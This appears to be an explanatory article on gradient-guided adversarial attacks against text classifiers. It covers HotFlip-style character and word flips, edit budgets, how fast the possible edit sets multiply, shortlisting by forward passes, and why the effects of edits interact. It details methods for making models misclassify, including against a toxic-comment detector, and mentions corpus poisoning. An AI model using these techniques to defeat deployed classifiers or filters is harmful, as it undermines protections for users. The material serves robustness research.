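# Combining several edits in gradient-guided attacks on text models

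## What a text attack may change, and how fast the possibilities multiply

An adversarial attack on a text model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model's output wrong, although a human reader would still get the answer right. Researchers attacked simple spam filters this way as early as 2004. Developers now attack their own models to learn how easily the models break and to collect examples for further training.

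A gradient-guided attack uses the model's derivatives to choose its changes. One calculation estimates how much each possible replacement for each character or word would reduce the model's performance if made alone. Most attacks need several changes, however, and changes that are good individually may not work well together. Trying every set of changes is impractical because the number of possible sets grows very quickly with their size.

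### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

A text classifier takes in a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Two datasets recur in work on attacking such models. AG's News contains news items, each with a title and a short description, sorted into four topics (World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology). *An Innovative Word Encoding Method For Text Classification Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) gives its size as 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items per topic. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains sentences from film reviews. Its two-class version, SST-2, labels sentences as positive or negative.

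The loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. For classifiers it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, give an example from AG's News, an item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto township, which their classifier put under World with 57% probability. That is a loss of about 0.56. Replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P moved the item to Science/Technology with 95%. World then had at most 5% left, which means a loss of at least 3.0, from one wrong letter. (The classifier was none too sure about this item to begin with, which helps.)

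The standard way to turn text into numbers for a network is one-hot coding. Each character becomes a row with one cell for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 in the cell for that character and 0 in the rest. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) used an alphabet of 70, with 26 letters, ten digits, 33 other characters and the new-line character. With a smaller alphabet of 60, a text of 200 characters fills a grid of 200 rows and 60 columns, and 200 of its 12,000 cells hold a 1. Replacing a character means moving the 1 in its row to another column. Word-level models use the same scheme with a column for every word in the vocabulary, so their grids are much wider. The AG's News dataset, for example, has about 70,000 distinct words.

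A forward pass runs the model from input to output and yields the loss. A backward pass then runs through the same calculation in reverse and yields the gradient, which gives, for each cell of the grid, the rate at which the loss would change if that cell's value rose slightly. The gradient is useful to an attacker because it also covers the 11,800 cells that hold a 0, which represent letters that are not in the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues score a replacement by comparing the gradient's entry for the new letter with its entry for the old one. One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to rank all 11,800 replacements by their estimated effect on the loss, while measuring those effects would take 11,800 forward passes.

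Text attacks are usually divided first by the attacker's access to the model, as in *destroR* (2025). A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can run the backward pass to compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs, and has to find weak spots by trial, for example by deleting one word at a time and recording how far the probability of the correct label falls. Developers who test their own model before release have white-box access, and Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that worst-case attacks with full knowledge of the model reveal much larger vulnerabilities than black-box attacks do.

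Character gradients also require a model that takes characters as input. Many current models first merge neighbouring characters into larger units, called tokens, so the input has no row per character to compute a gradient for. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) attacks such models with Charmer, an algorithm that ranks positions by trial runs of the model rather than by gradients.

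### Edits, budgets and distances

An edit is one change to the input text: replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping characters, or replacing a word. A flip replaces one character or word with another at the same position. Replacement is by far the most common kind of change in the literature covered by *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021).

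The budget, written r, is the largest number of edits the attacker may make. Ebrahimi and colleagues set it at 10% of the characters in their main test, or 20 edits in a text of 200 characters. Their attack rarely needed that many. On average it changed 4.18% of the characters before the classifier failed, which is about eight in a text of that length.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are at distance 1 from "Hello", while "Haloo" is at distance 2. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "teh" for "the", is one edit to the person who makes it but counts as two in edit distance, because the definition has no swap operation.

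Hamming distance, a simpler measure than edit distance, is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. The two measures mostly agree for flips but can differ widely for insertions. Adding one letter at the start of a text is an edit distance of 1, but it pushes every later character one place to the right, which changes nearly every row of the one-hot grid. Ebrahimi and colleagues limit this effect by padding each word separately, so that an inserted letter shifts only the rest of its own word. Even then, an insertion that a reader would count as one edit takes several changes to the grid.

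### What counts as success

Attack success rate is the share of inputs the model originally gets right for which the attack finds a text that makes it fail. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use the whole budget. If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test texts right and an attack makes it fail on 600 of those, the success rate is 75% and the accuracy after the attack is 20%.

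That 20% is an upper bound on the robust accuracy, because a better attack might break some of the 200 survivors. Only an exhaustive search or a proof can show that a given text is safe from every permitted set of edits.

Papers also use different denominators for the success rate, so their figures are comparable only when the denominators match. The formula in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set, which would turn the 75% above into 60%. This makes a poor classifier look harder to attack than it is, because a model that is right half the time can never show a success rate above 50%.

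### Keeping the meaning

An attack proves little if the edit changes the correct answer. Character edits are less likely to do this. As Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, a misspelling preserves the meaning as long as the reader can correct it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues checked this with crowd workers. They took 600 AG's News items that their classifier had labelled correctly, altered half of them so that the classifier mislabelled them, and had at least three people label each item. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the untouched items and 85.71% on the altered ones. The result probably does not hold for the full budget, since 20 typos in 200 characters would put one in about every second word. A typo can also produce a different real word, as when "ships" loses its first letter, so Ebrahimi and colleagues reject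 character edits whose result is already in the vocabulary.

Replacing a whole word can easily change what a text means. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes the sentiment, so a model should change its prediction. Attackers therefore restrict which words may replace which. In the word-level version of HotFlip, the two words must be the same part of speech, and their embeddings must have a cosine similarity above 0.8. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word, and words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The attacker may not replace stop words such as "the" and "of", or replace a word with another form of itself. Under these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool their model with one or two flips on only 41 sentences, 2% of the SST test sentences it had classified correctly.

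Even rules like these do not guarantee that an edit preserves the meaning. "Good" and "bad" are both adjectives, so the part-of-speech rule allows that swap, and only the similarity threshold can block it. Embeddings are an unreliable measure of similarity. Roth and colleagues note that opposites such as "fast" and "slow" often have similar embeddings because they appear in the same contexts. A common fix, counter-fitting, adjusts the embeddings after training to move synonyms closer together and merely related words further apart.

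Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits made by two published synonym attacks preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". The average ratings were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules, with a word-similarity threshold of 0.9, a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 and a grammar checker. Human ratings rose to about 4, but the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on all five datasets. On one set of film-review sentences, it fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Most of the fall came from the word-similarity threshold. Removing only that threshold raised the film-review figure to 52.9%, while removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%. The success rate of a word-level attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules it followed.

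### Counting the sets

In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 60, an attacker can replace each character with any of 59 others, which gives 200 × 59 = 11,800 single flips. On average, AG's News items are slightly longer than 200 characters and SST-2 sentences are about 100. For a set of three flips, the attacker can choose the positions in 1,313,400 ways and the replacement characters in 59³ = 205,379 ways, which gives about 2.7 × 10¹¹ combinations. This count ignores order, since the same three flips produce the same text in any order.

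The last column of the table shows how long an exhaustive search would take on a machine that classifies 10,000 texts a second.

| Flips in the set | Possible sets | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,800 | about 1 second |
| 2 | 6.9 × 10⁷ | about 2 hours |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | about 10 months |
| 4 | 7.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 2,500 years |

With 20 flips, the full 10% budget, there are about 4 × 10⁶² sets.

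Insertions and deletions add to the count and complicate it, because different edits can produce the same text. For example, deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo". Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues handle this by writing a blank before, between and after all the characters, so that "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_". Every edit of distance 1 is then a replacement in one of these slots. Replacing a blank with a letter is an insertion, replacing a letter with a blank is a deletion, and replacing a letter with another letter is a flip. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 slots, and each can hold any of the q letters of the alphabet or a blank, so one edit leads to at most (2n + 1)(q + 1) texts, which is 24,461 in the example.

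Repeating the step k times, and allowing for the text to grow by one character each time, gives their upper bound on N, the number of texts within edit distance k. For the lower bound they count only the texts that arise from adding up to k characters at the front. Together, for any alphabet with more than one character:

(qᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (q − 1) ≤ N ≤ (q + 1)ᵏ · (2(n + k) − 1)ᵏ

Both bounds grow exponentially in k. The lower bound is very loose because it ignores every edit inside the text. In the example with k = 3, it is 219,661, while the upper bound is about 1.5 × 10¹³. Counting flips gives a much higher lower bound, since all 2.7 × 10¹¹ three-flip texts are different and lie within distance 3. Algorithms for the exact number exist, but they are complicated, and an attacker gains little from knowing it.

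Counts on real data look similar. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) report in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that a single edit could produce up to 33,742 texts from one SST-2 example and up to 85,686 from one AG's News example. Because these sets are so large, their exhaustive check of a classifier stopped at distance 1. An earlier study by Huang and colleagues allowed only replacements by neighbouring keys on an English keyboard, and the corresponding maxima were 206 and 722.

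Restrictions of that kind leave fewer choices for each edit, but the number of combinations still grows quickly. A text of 40 words with ten permitted synonyms for each has only 400 possible single replacements, fewer than a short string of characters has, but 9.9 million possible sets of three. No fast algorithm is likely to find the best set in every case, because the problem is NP-hard even for some simple classifiers. Attackers therefore build their sets from estimates of the effect of single edits, and may miss the best set.

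## Estimating the effect of one edit from one gradient

HotFlip treats the loss as linear and scores a flip by subtracting the old letter's gradient entry from the new letter's. Insertions and deletions need a longer sum because they shift the letters that follow.

### A flip as a step in the grid

Let x be the one-hot grid of a text and J(x) the loss, with the correct label held fixed. Ebrahimi and colleagues write a flip from a to b at position i as a vector v that has −1 in the cell for a and +1 in the cell for b, both in row i, and 0 elsewhere, so the grid of the new text is exactly x + v.

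For a very small step in some direction, the loss changes by the directional derivative: multiply each cell of the gradient by the matching cell of the step, and add up the products. HotFlip applies this rule to the whole of v, although v is not small. Only two cells of v differ from zero, so only two terms remain. With gᵢ(b) for the gradient entry in row i and column b:

J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

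Take an alphabet of three letters and the one-word text "bac", followed by an empty slot that holds a padding symbol. Suppose the backward pass returns these invented values:

| Position | a | b | c | padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now b) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 (now a) | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 (now c) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 (now padding) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Six flips are possible, each replacing one letter of the word with another. The best changes the second letter from a to b, raising the loss by an estimated 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. The table's largest entry is 0.6, for an a in third place, but the c already there has an entry of 0.4, so changing it to an a would raise the loss by only an estimated 0.2. Changing it to a b would lower the loss by an estimated 0.3.

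The estimate can also use embeddings. Most models begin by multiplying each one-hot row by a table with one embedding per letter or word. By the chain rule, the gradient entry for a word is then the dot product of its embedding with h, the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. The score for replacing word a with word b becomes (e_b − e_a) · h, where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses this form to search for short word sequences that mislead a model when placed in front of any input. Scoring a whole vocabulary at one position takes one dot product per word, which required less computation than a forward pass for every model in the paper.

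### Insertions and deletions as chains of flips

HotFlip treats an insertion as a flip at the insertion point followed by a flip at each later position in the word, and adds up the estimated gains. For example, inserting a c after the b in "bac" gives "bcac". The second position changes from a to c (0.6), the third from c to a (0.2) and the fourth from padding to c (0.4), for a total estimated gain of 1.2. In a deletion, the later letters move left and padding fills the gap at the end.

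*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) adds swaps of neighbouring letters, each of which is two flips. The table compares one edit of each kind.

| Edit to "bac" | Result | Flips (N) | Sum of gains | Sum divided by √(2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the a to b | bbc | 1 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Swap the first two letters | abc | 2 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
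| Insert c after the b | bcac | 3 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| Delete the b | ac | 3 | 0.7 | 0.29 |

HotFlip ranks edits by the score in the last column. A chain of N flips puts −1 in N cells and +1 in N others, so its vector has length √(2N). The sum can be larger for a longer vector just because more cells are included. Dividing the sum by the length gives the gain per unit of distance in the grid, which moves the flip ahead of the insertion in the example.

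One weakness in the case for dividing is that the budget counts an insertion as one edit however many rows it changes, so an attacker who trusted the sums would use them undivided. A better argument for dividing is that estimates become less reliable as the step gets longer. In practice the choice seems to matter little. In their translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues tried dividing by √(2N) and by 2N, and found that normalising had little impact.

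All the entries in such a sum come from the gradient of the original text. An insertion at the front of a ten-letter word adds up to eleven flips, each scored as if the others had not happened, so the estimate for even one insertion assumes that the effects of flips add up. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid this series of flips by using blank slots, which turn an insertion into one replacement. But the model never receives the blanks as input, so they have no gradient entries, and finding the effect of filling one requires running the model.

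Chains also take longer to score. Ebrahimi and colleagues say that insertions and deletions are slower by a factor of n, the maximum number of characters in a word, and they used only flips when generating texts for adversarial training. When they attacked AG's News with all three operations available, about 80% of the chosen edits were flips, and there were twice as many deletions as insertions.

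### Why the estimate can be wrong for a single flip

An attacker on an image classifier can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but an attacker on a text model can't change a letter only slightly. Every flip moves the input a distance of √2, from one corner of the grid's space to another. The points in between would be texts with a mixture of letters in the same place, such as 70% of an "a" and 30% of a "b", and the model never receives such inputs.

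If we move along that line anyway, with t going from 0 at the old letter to 1 at the new one, the first-order estimate is the slope of the loss at t = 0, while the true gain is the average slope from t = 0 to t = 1. Suppose the flip with the highest estimate in the example, 0.9, actually changes the loss by 0.9t − 0.7t². At t = 1 the gain is only 0.2. Changing the first letter from b to a has an estimate of 0.5, but if it actually changes the loss by 0.5t + 0.4t², it gains 0.9, and choosing by the gradient would give the wrong flip.

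The size of the estimate can be far off even for a very simple classifier. For example, a classifier might add up a weight for each letter to get a total z, and give the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 3 the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. A flip that lowers z by 4 reduces the probability to 27% and raises the loss to 1.31, a gain of 1.26. The gradient predicts a gain of only 0.19, because the loss is almost flat where the classifier is confident. The ranking of flips is still right, since a flip that lowers z further has both a higher estimate and a higher true gain. In a deep network the ranking can also be wrong, because the loss can curve differently for each flip.

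Character-level models may be especially prone to such errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared their classifier's internal representations of words before and after one edit. The nearest neighbours of "loral", made from "local", included "moral" and "coral", and those of "taln", made from "talk", included "tall", "tale" and "talent". In these examples the original word was no longer among the five nearest. The gradient at the original word probably contains little information about points that far away.

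On real models, the ranking appears useful but noisy. For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 between estimated and true increases in loss on texts with one flip in every word. The estimates varied less than the true increases.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested how well a one-hot gradient ranks single-token replacements in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Their objective differed from an attacker's, since they were looking for texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of the model, but they used the same kind of gradient. For 50 features, they drew replacements from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens and counted those that helped. The helpful replacements were spread almost evenly over these ranks, but the top ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain.

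The gradient did better over the whole vocabulary, where well-ranked tokens helped more often than poorly ranked ones. But it systematically underrated some replacements, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which improved the result despite being ranked near the very bottom. The gradient thus seems able to separate promising regions of the vocabulary from poor ones, and it occasionally ranks an excellent replacement near the top, but the exact order among the top thousand tokens means little.

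The starting point also affects the quality of the estimate. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers built on BERT, a language model trained partly to fill in words hidden behind a mask token. They replaced the original word with the mask, took the gradient there and estimated the effect of changing the mask to each word in the vocabulary. This needs a forward and a backward pass for every position, while the ordinary estimate needs one of each for the whole text. Even so, for the same computing time, it came closer to the results of an exhaustive check than estimates taken at the original words. A likely reason is that the mask is a more neutral starting point and appears often in BERT's training.

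### Shortlists and forward passes

Because of these errors, attackers commonly use the gradient only to make a shortlist. They then run the model on each text on the list and keep the one with the highest measured loss. For the 200-character text with 11,800 possible flips, a shortlist of 20 requires one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient, then 20 more forward passes to measure the losses.

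In their attacks on a sentiment classifier, Wallace and colleagues used the gradient to shortlist 20 words per position, then chose among them by true loss. They report that this worked much better than taking the top-ranked word by gradient.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, tested a similar change on a character-level classifier that detects toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions. Ordinary HotFlip, with a beam search that kept ten partly edited texts at each step, needed 4.5 flips on average to change the prediction. A variant that used gradients to discard weak flips and forward passes to choose among the rest needed 3.2, although it kept only three texts at each step. The variant took nearly four times as long per flip and nearly three times as long per attack.

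The difference of 1.3 flips agrees fairly well with the original HotFlip conference poster, where Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the gradient-based search needs one more flip on average to fool the classifier but runs significantly faster. An attacker who can make only a few flips will probably prefer the search that uses forward passes, while a developer who has to generate millions of training texts may accept the extra flip to save time.

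A good edit is missed if its estimated effect is too low to put it on the shortlist. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by sorting all replacements by estimated effect and testing them in order until a set number in a row fail, rather than testing a fixed number. That limit was between 128 and 2,048 failures in their experiments. They then try words that have worked on many other texts with the same label, which can find replacements whose effect the gradient underestimated. Without the stopping rule, the procedure tests every replacement, which took 12 minutes per text on AG's News and about 7 on a set of film reviews.

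Attackers can also build the shortlist without a gradient. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' Charmer algorithm places a space in each slot of the text in turn, measures the loss, and then tries every character in the slots where the loss was highest. Their longest AG's News text has 844 characters, so it has 1,689 slots. With an alphabet of 60 characters, checking every one-character edit would take up to 103,029 forward passes. Charmer would need 1,872 if it kept three slots, which is still many more than a gradient shortlist needs.

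### What one edit can achieve

Changing one well-chosen character is sometimes enough to change a classifier's prediction. Besides the item with "mooP", Ebrahimi and colleagues give an example about Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, and the Labour Party. Their classifier labeled it World with 75% probability. Changing "opposition" to "oBposition" changed the label to Business with 94% probability and raised the loss from 0.29 to at least 2.8. Both examples were hand-picked, and the average attack needed several edits.

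Their word-level test on SST gave a much weaker result. Under the strict replacement rules, one or two flips fooled a convolutional network on only 41 sentences, or 2%. Some successes make intuitive sense. For example, in a scathing review that called "enigma" a good name for a film, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the prediction.

The low figure is more likely due to the rules than to the gradient. With so few permitted replacements per word, even a perfect ranking would help little. Results from Xu and colleagues support this explanation. They allowed one word replacement per text and required only that a sentence-similarity score stay above 0.8. Their attack first used the gradient method to find the 50 words that most often changed a classifier's prediction, then tried those words at different positions in each text. Against a BERT classifier, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG's News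 texts, 93.5% of the film reviews and 82.1% of SST-2 sentences. The two studies attacked different models, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

A sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8 is easy to meet when only one word changes, particularly in AG's News texts, which average 43 words in this study. Human raters judged that the edited text kept its original label in 87% of cases on AG's News and 93% on the film reviews, and their average ratings for similarity of meaning were 3.47 and 4.02 out of 5. So some of the successful one-word attacks, especially on news items, had changed what the text was about.

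## Why the effects of edits do not add up

The gradient scores each edit as if it were the only one. An attacker who wants to make two edits can add their scores, but the sum can be wrong because either score may be inaccurate by itself or because each edit may change the effect of the other.

### The cross term

Let u and v be the vectors of two flips at different positions, and let g be the gradient at the current text. A more accurate formula for the loss also uses second derivatives. These form a table H, the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of cells in the one-hot grid. The entry gives the rate at which the gradient at one cell changes as the value in the other cell rises. To second order:

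J(x + u + v) ≈ J(x) + g·u + g·v + ½uᵀHu + ½vᵀHv + uᵀHv

The terms g·u and g·v are the first-order estimates for the two flips. Each term with ½ corrects one of these estimates for the curvature of the loss along that flip, and it applies even if the attacker makes only that flip. The cross term uᵀHv appears only when the attacker makes both flips.

The interaction of two edits is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, which simplifies to:

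I(u, v) = J(x + u + v) − J(x + u) − J(x + v) + J(x)

If we put the second-order formula into this definition, everything cancels except uᵀHv. The definition needs no derivatives, so anyone who can run the model can measure an interaction exactly with four forward passes.

Now let e(u) be the error of a single estimate, J(x + u) − J(x) − g·u. Then the following holds exactly, with no approximation:

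J(x + u + v) − J(x) = g·u + g·v + e(u) + e(v) + I(u, v)

For flips, the cross term is short. If u changes a to b at position i and v changes c to d at position j, only four entries of H matter:

uᵀHv = H(ib, jd) − H(ib, jc) − H(ia, jd) + H(ia, jc)

This is roughly how much making flip v would change the gradient's score for flip u, gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a). A set of r edits has r single-edit errors and r(r − 1)/2 pairwise interactions, so a full budget of 20 edits has 20 single-edit errors and 190 pairwise interactions, plus any effects that appear only when three or more edits combine.

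### Redundant edits and edits that need each other

Two simple functions show how far the sum of the edits' separate effects can overestimate or underestimate their combined effect. Let u and v now each equal 1 if the attacker makes the corresponding edit and 0 if not, and let each function give the resulting increase in loss.

| Increase in loss | Each edit alone | Sum of estimates | Both edits | Interaction |
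|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − (1 − 0.6u)(1 − 0.6v) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0.2u + 0.2v + 0.9uv | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | +0.9 |

Multiplying out the first function gives 0.6u + 0.6v − 0.36uv. In both functions, the gradient at the starting point exactly predicts the effect of each edit alone, so the error in the sum comes entirely from the interaction between the edits. An attacker who had to choose between the two pairs would take the first, with a predicted gain of 1.2 against 0.4, and would end up with 0.84 instead of 1.3. Testing each edit separately with a forward pass would not change this choice, because the tests would give the same values, 0.6 and 0.2.

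The edits in the first function are redundant. The formula is the same as for the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds, when each has a 60% chance. A second attempt is worth less once the first may have worked. (This kind of diminishing return, which mathematicians call submodularity, is good news for greedy search.)

The edits in the second function are complementary, meaning that they work only together. This can happen when the text contains redundant evidence. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "lifeless", disguising one word still leaves the other as evidence of the sentiment, so the prediction changes only when both are disguised.

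Two edits that each help alone can also cancel. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) discuss a network that computes XOR, so its output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on and low otherwise. If this were the loss, it would be u + v − 2uv. Starting from u = v = 0, the sum of the gradients predicts that turning both inputs on will increase the loss by 2, but the actual change is 0.

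Negation shows how the effects of two edits can fail to add up. In one example, DistilBERT, a small transformer, labelled "this movie was not bad" positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch labelled it negative with 97.6%. For a model that handles negation, deleting "not" makes the sentence negative, and so does changing "bad" to "good", but doing both produces "this movie was good", which is positive. Those edits change the meaning, so they would not count as an attack, but a model that combines words in this way may also combine the effects of permitted edits non-additively.

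### Where interactions come from

The output layer creates interactions between edits even if everything before it is additive. In the earlier example of a simple classifier that adds up letter weights to a total z, one flip that lowers z from 3 to −1 raises the loss by 1.26. Two such flips lower z to −5 and raise the loss by 4.96, which is 2.43 more than the sum of their separate effects. The same flips look redundant when measured by the probability of the correct label. Each alone lowers it by 68 percentage points, but both together lower it by only 95, because little probability is left after the first flip. The sign of an interaction therefore depends on whether the attacker measures loss or probability.

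Some attacks avoid this source by using the model's raw scores. For Charmer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues define the loss as the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. If the scores have not been converted into probabilities, the effects of two flips like those in the example add up.

Pooling can also keep the effects of edits from adding up. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) analyses a word-level convolutional network in which each filter scores every short window of words, and the next layer receives only the filter's highest score. Suppose that score is 1.0, and one edit would raise one window's score to 1.8 while another would raise a different window's score to 1.5. The edits would add 0.8 and 0.5 separately but only 0.8 together.

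Lowering a pooled score is harder to predict. Suppose two windows score 2.0 and 1.9, all others score 0, and each of the two can be brought down to 0 by a separate edit. Editing only the top window lowers the maximum by 0.1, because the second window then sets it. Editing only the second window does nothing, and editing both lowers the maximum by 2.0. The gradient passes only through the top window, so it predicts a drop of 2.0 for the first edit and zero for the second. These predictions happen to add up to the correct total, because the first is too high by 1.9 and the interaction between the edits adds the same amount to the actual drop. But an attacker is unlikely to choose the second edit when its estimated effect is zero.

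Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, combine words through attention. At each position, the model computes weights for the words it can draw on and takes a weighted sum of their values. One edit can change a word's weight and another its value, and the model multiplies the two. If a word has a weight of 0.02 and all values are 0, raising its weight to 0.9 alone leaves the sum at 0. Changing its value to 5 alone adds 0.1, while making both edits adds 4.5.

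The attention weights also sum to 1, so more weight on one word means less on the rest. They come from a softmax, a function that flattens out when one word already has nearly all the weight. The gradient there is close to zero, even for a change that would move the weight elsewhere. *AtP* (2024), a study of estimates for a model's internal components, found many important effects that linear estimates missed for this reason.

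Parts of a model can also compensate for each other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) applied a four-run formula like the one above to layers of a language model that had to complete "lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX" with a later year. One early layer partly compensated for two of its neighbours, so disabling a layer and its backup together should do more damage than the two separate tests suggest. If two edits each disrupted one layer of such a pair, they would likewise have more effect together than their separate effects suggest, although the study did not test edits to the text.

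Two edits in the same word are especially likely to interact. In a model with a fixed vocabulary of whole words, one typo in "terrible" turns it into an unknown word. A second typo leaves it unknown, so it has no further effect. In a character-level model, changing one letter can move the word's internal representation a long way, as it did for "local" and "loral". A second change then acts on a different representation from the one used to compute the gradient.

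Insertions also interfere with later edits by shifting the characters that follow. Using the table of gradient values for "bac", we estimated a gain of 1.2 from inserting a c after the b and 0.9 from flipping the a to b, for a sum of 2.1. But the insertion moves the a from the second position to the third. Both edits together produce "bcbc", and scoring that text directly with the same gradient gives 0.6 for the c in second place, −0.3 for the b in third and 0.4 for the c in fourth, a total of only 0.7. This gap would exist even if the loss were linear.

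Lei and colleagues faced a larger version of this problem when they paraphrased whole sentences. A paraphrase usually changes the number of words, so a gradient computed before the paraphrase may no longer match the right positions. For that step, they ignored the gradient and compared paraphrases by the model's output.

In models that read tokens, an edit can also change how the text is split. If "terrible" is one token, a typo may break it into three, which changes the input at that point and moves every later token two places along. A second typo in the word then alters one of those pieces or changes the split again. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared the activations of GPT-2, an early language model, on clean and altered texts. For typos and word changes, its similarity scores mix the change in the model's representation with the effects of the new split and the shifted positions.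 An attack that replaces one token with another and keeps the rest fixed avoids most of these effects, but it cannot freely make ordinary typos.

### How well summed estimates match the truth

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested summed estimates directly for translation. For each sentence in a German test set, they picked the flip with the highest estimate in every word, made all these flips at once, and compared the sum of the estimates with the true increase in loss. The Spearman rank correlation between the two was 0.61. The sums were less spread out than the true increases, which they attribute to the linear approximation.

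They conclude that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits. The test only partly supports this, because it compares different sentences, while an attacker must compare different sets of edits to the same sentence. Sentence length may also account for some of the correlation. A longer sentence has more words to flip, so its sum has more terms. Its loss is also a sum over the words of the translation, and longer sentences usually have longer translations. Both sums could therefore rise with length even if the gradient were poor at choosing between edits.

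The test also cannot show what causes the errors. The gap between the summed estimates and the true joint gain includes both the error of each estimate and all the interactions, and these may partly cancel, as in the pooling example. Measuring each flip alone and comparing the sum of the true gains with the joint gain would easily separate them. For a sentence of 20 words, this takes 22 forward passes. Ebrahimi and colleagues report only the combined comparison.

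Gradient estimates can be far off even for a single edit, as the tests on Gemma 2 2B showed. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) ranked single-token replacements by gradient and by true effect in attacks on document-search models. Its brief description suggests that the replacement ranked first by gradient was the best one 9% of the time and among the best ten 58% of the time. To reduce this error, *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that language models handle badly, considers only replacements whose embeddings are close to the current token's, where a linear estimate is most accurate.

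The size of the errors also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared first-order estimates with true effects in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which was not distinguishable from zero. These estimates were for replacing internal activations, so the figures do not carry over to typos. But they are a good reason not to assume that the 0.61 from a 2018 translation model applies to a current transformer.

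### Measuring interactions between words

Few studies measure how two adversarial edits interact. The closest evidence comes from research on explaining predictions, where researchers change the text by hiding words.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) replaced random subsets of words, sentences or image patches with a mask and recorded the model's output for each version. They then tried to predict the outputs for new masks. A purely additive model, with one weight for each masked part, stopped improving as they gave it more data. A model that included interactions kept improving and matched the outputs about 15% to 25% better on average across four datasets. In one of these, DistilBERT classified the sentiment of film reviews of 256 to 512 words. *SPEX* (2025), an earlier version of the method, also clearly beat additive explanations on long inputs in three text datasets.

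The number of important interactions seems manageable. Butler and colleagues needed only about 200 terms to match the accuracy of their full model on the film reviews and on an image-captioning task. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found that a small set of strong interactions dominates the outputs of large language models, and that most of these interactions involve few words. If the same holds for edits, pairs and small groups would account for most of the difference between the edits' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects.

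It is less clear that an attacker could find those pairs from single scores. Butler and colleagues report that strong interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that when a group of words matters, so do the smaller groups inside it. This would help gradient shortlists if it meant that edits which work well together also have an effect alone on the original text. However, they measure a word's effect as an average over random masks, which hide about half of the other words. The function uv counts as hierarchical under this measure, because switching on u adds 1 when v is on and nothing when v is off, which averages to 0.5. An attacker starts from the original text, where v is off, so switching on u alone has no effect.

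Some evidence comes from adversarial texts. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) used TextFooler to attack a convolutional classifier on AG's News, then masked random words in the altered texts. Masking 40% of the words restored the correct label in half of the cases. According to the paper, this happens because masking breaks up the interaction between the replaced words.

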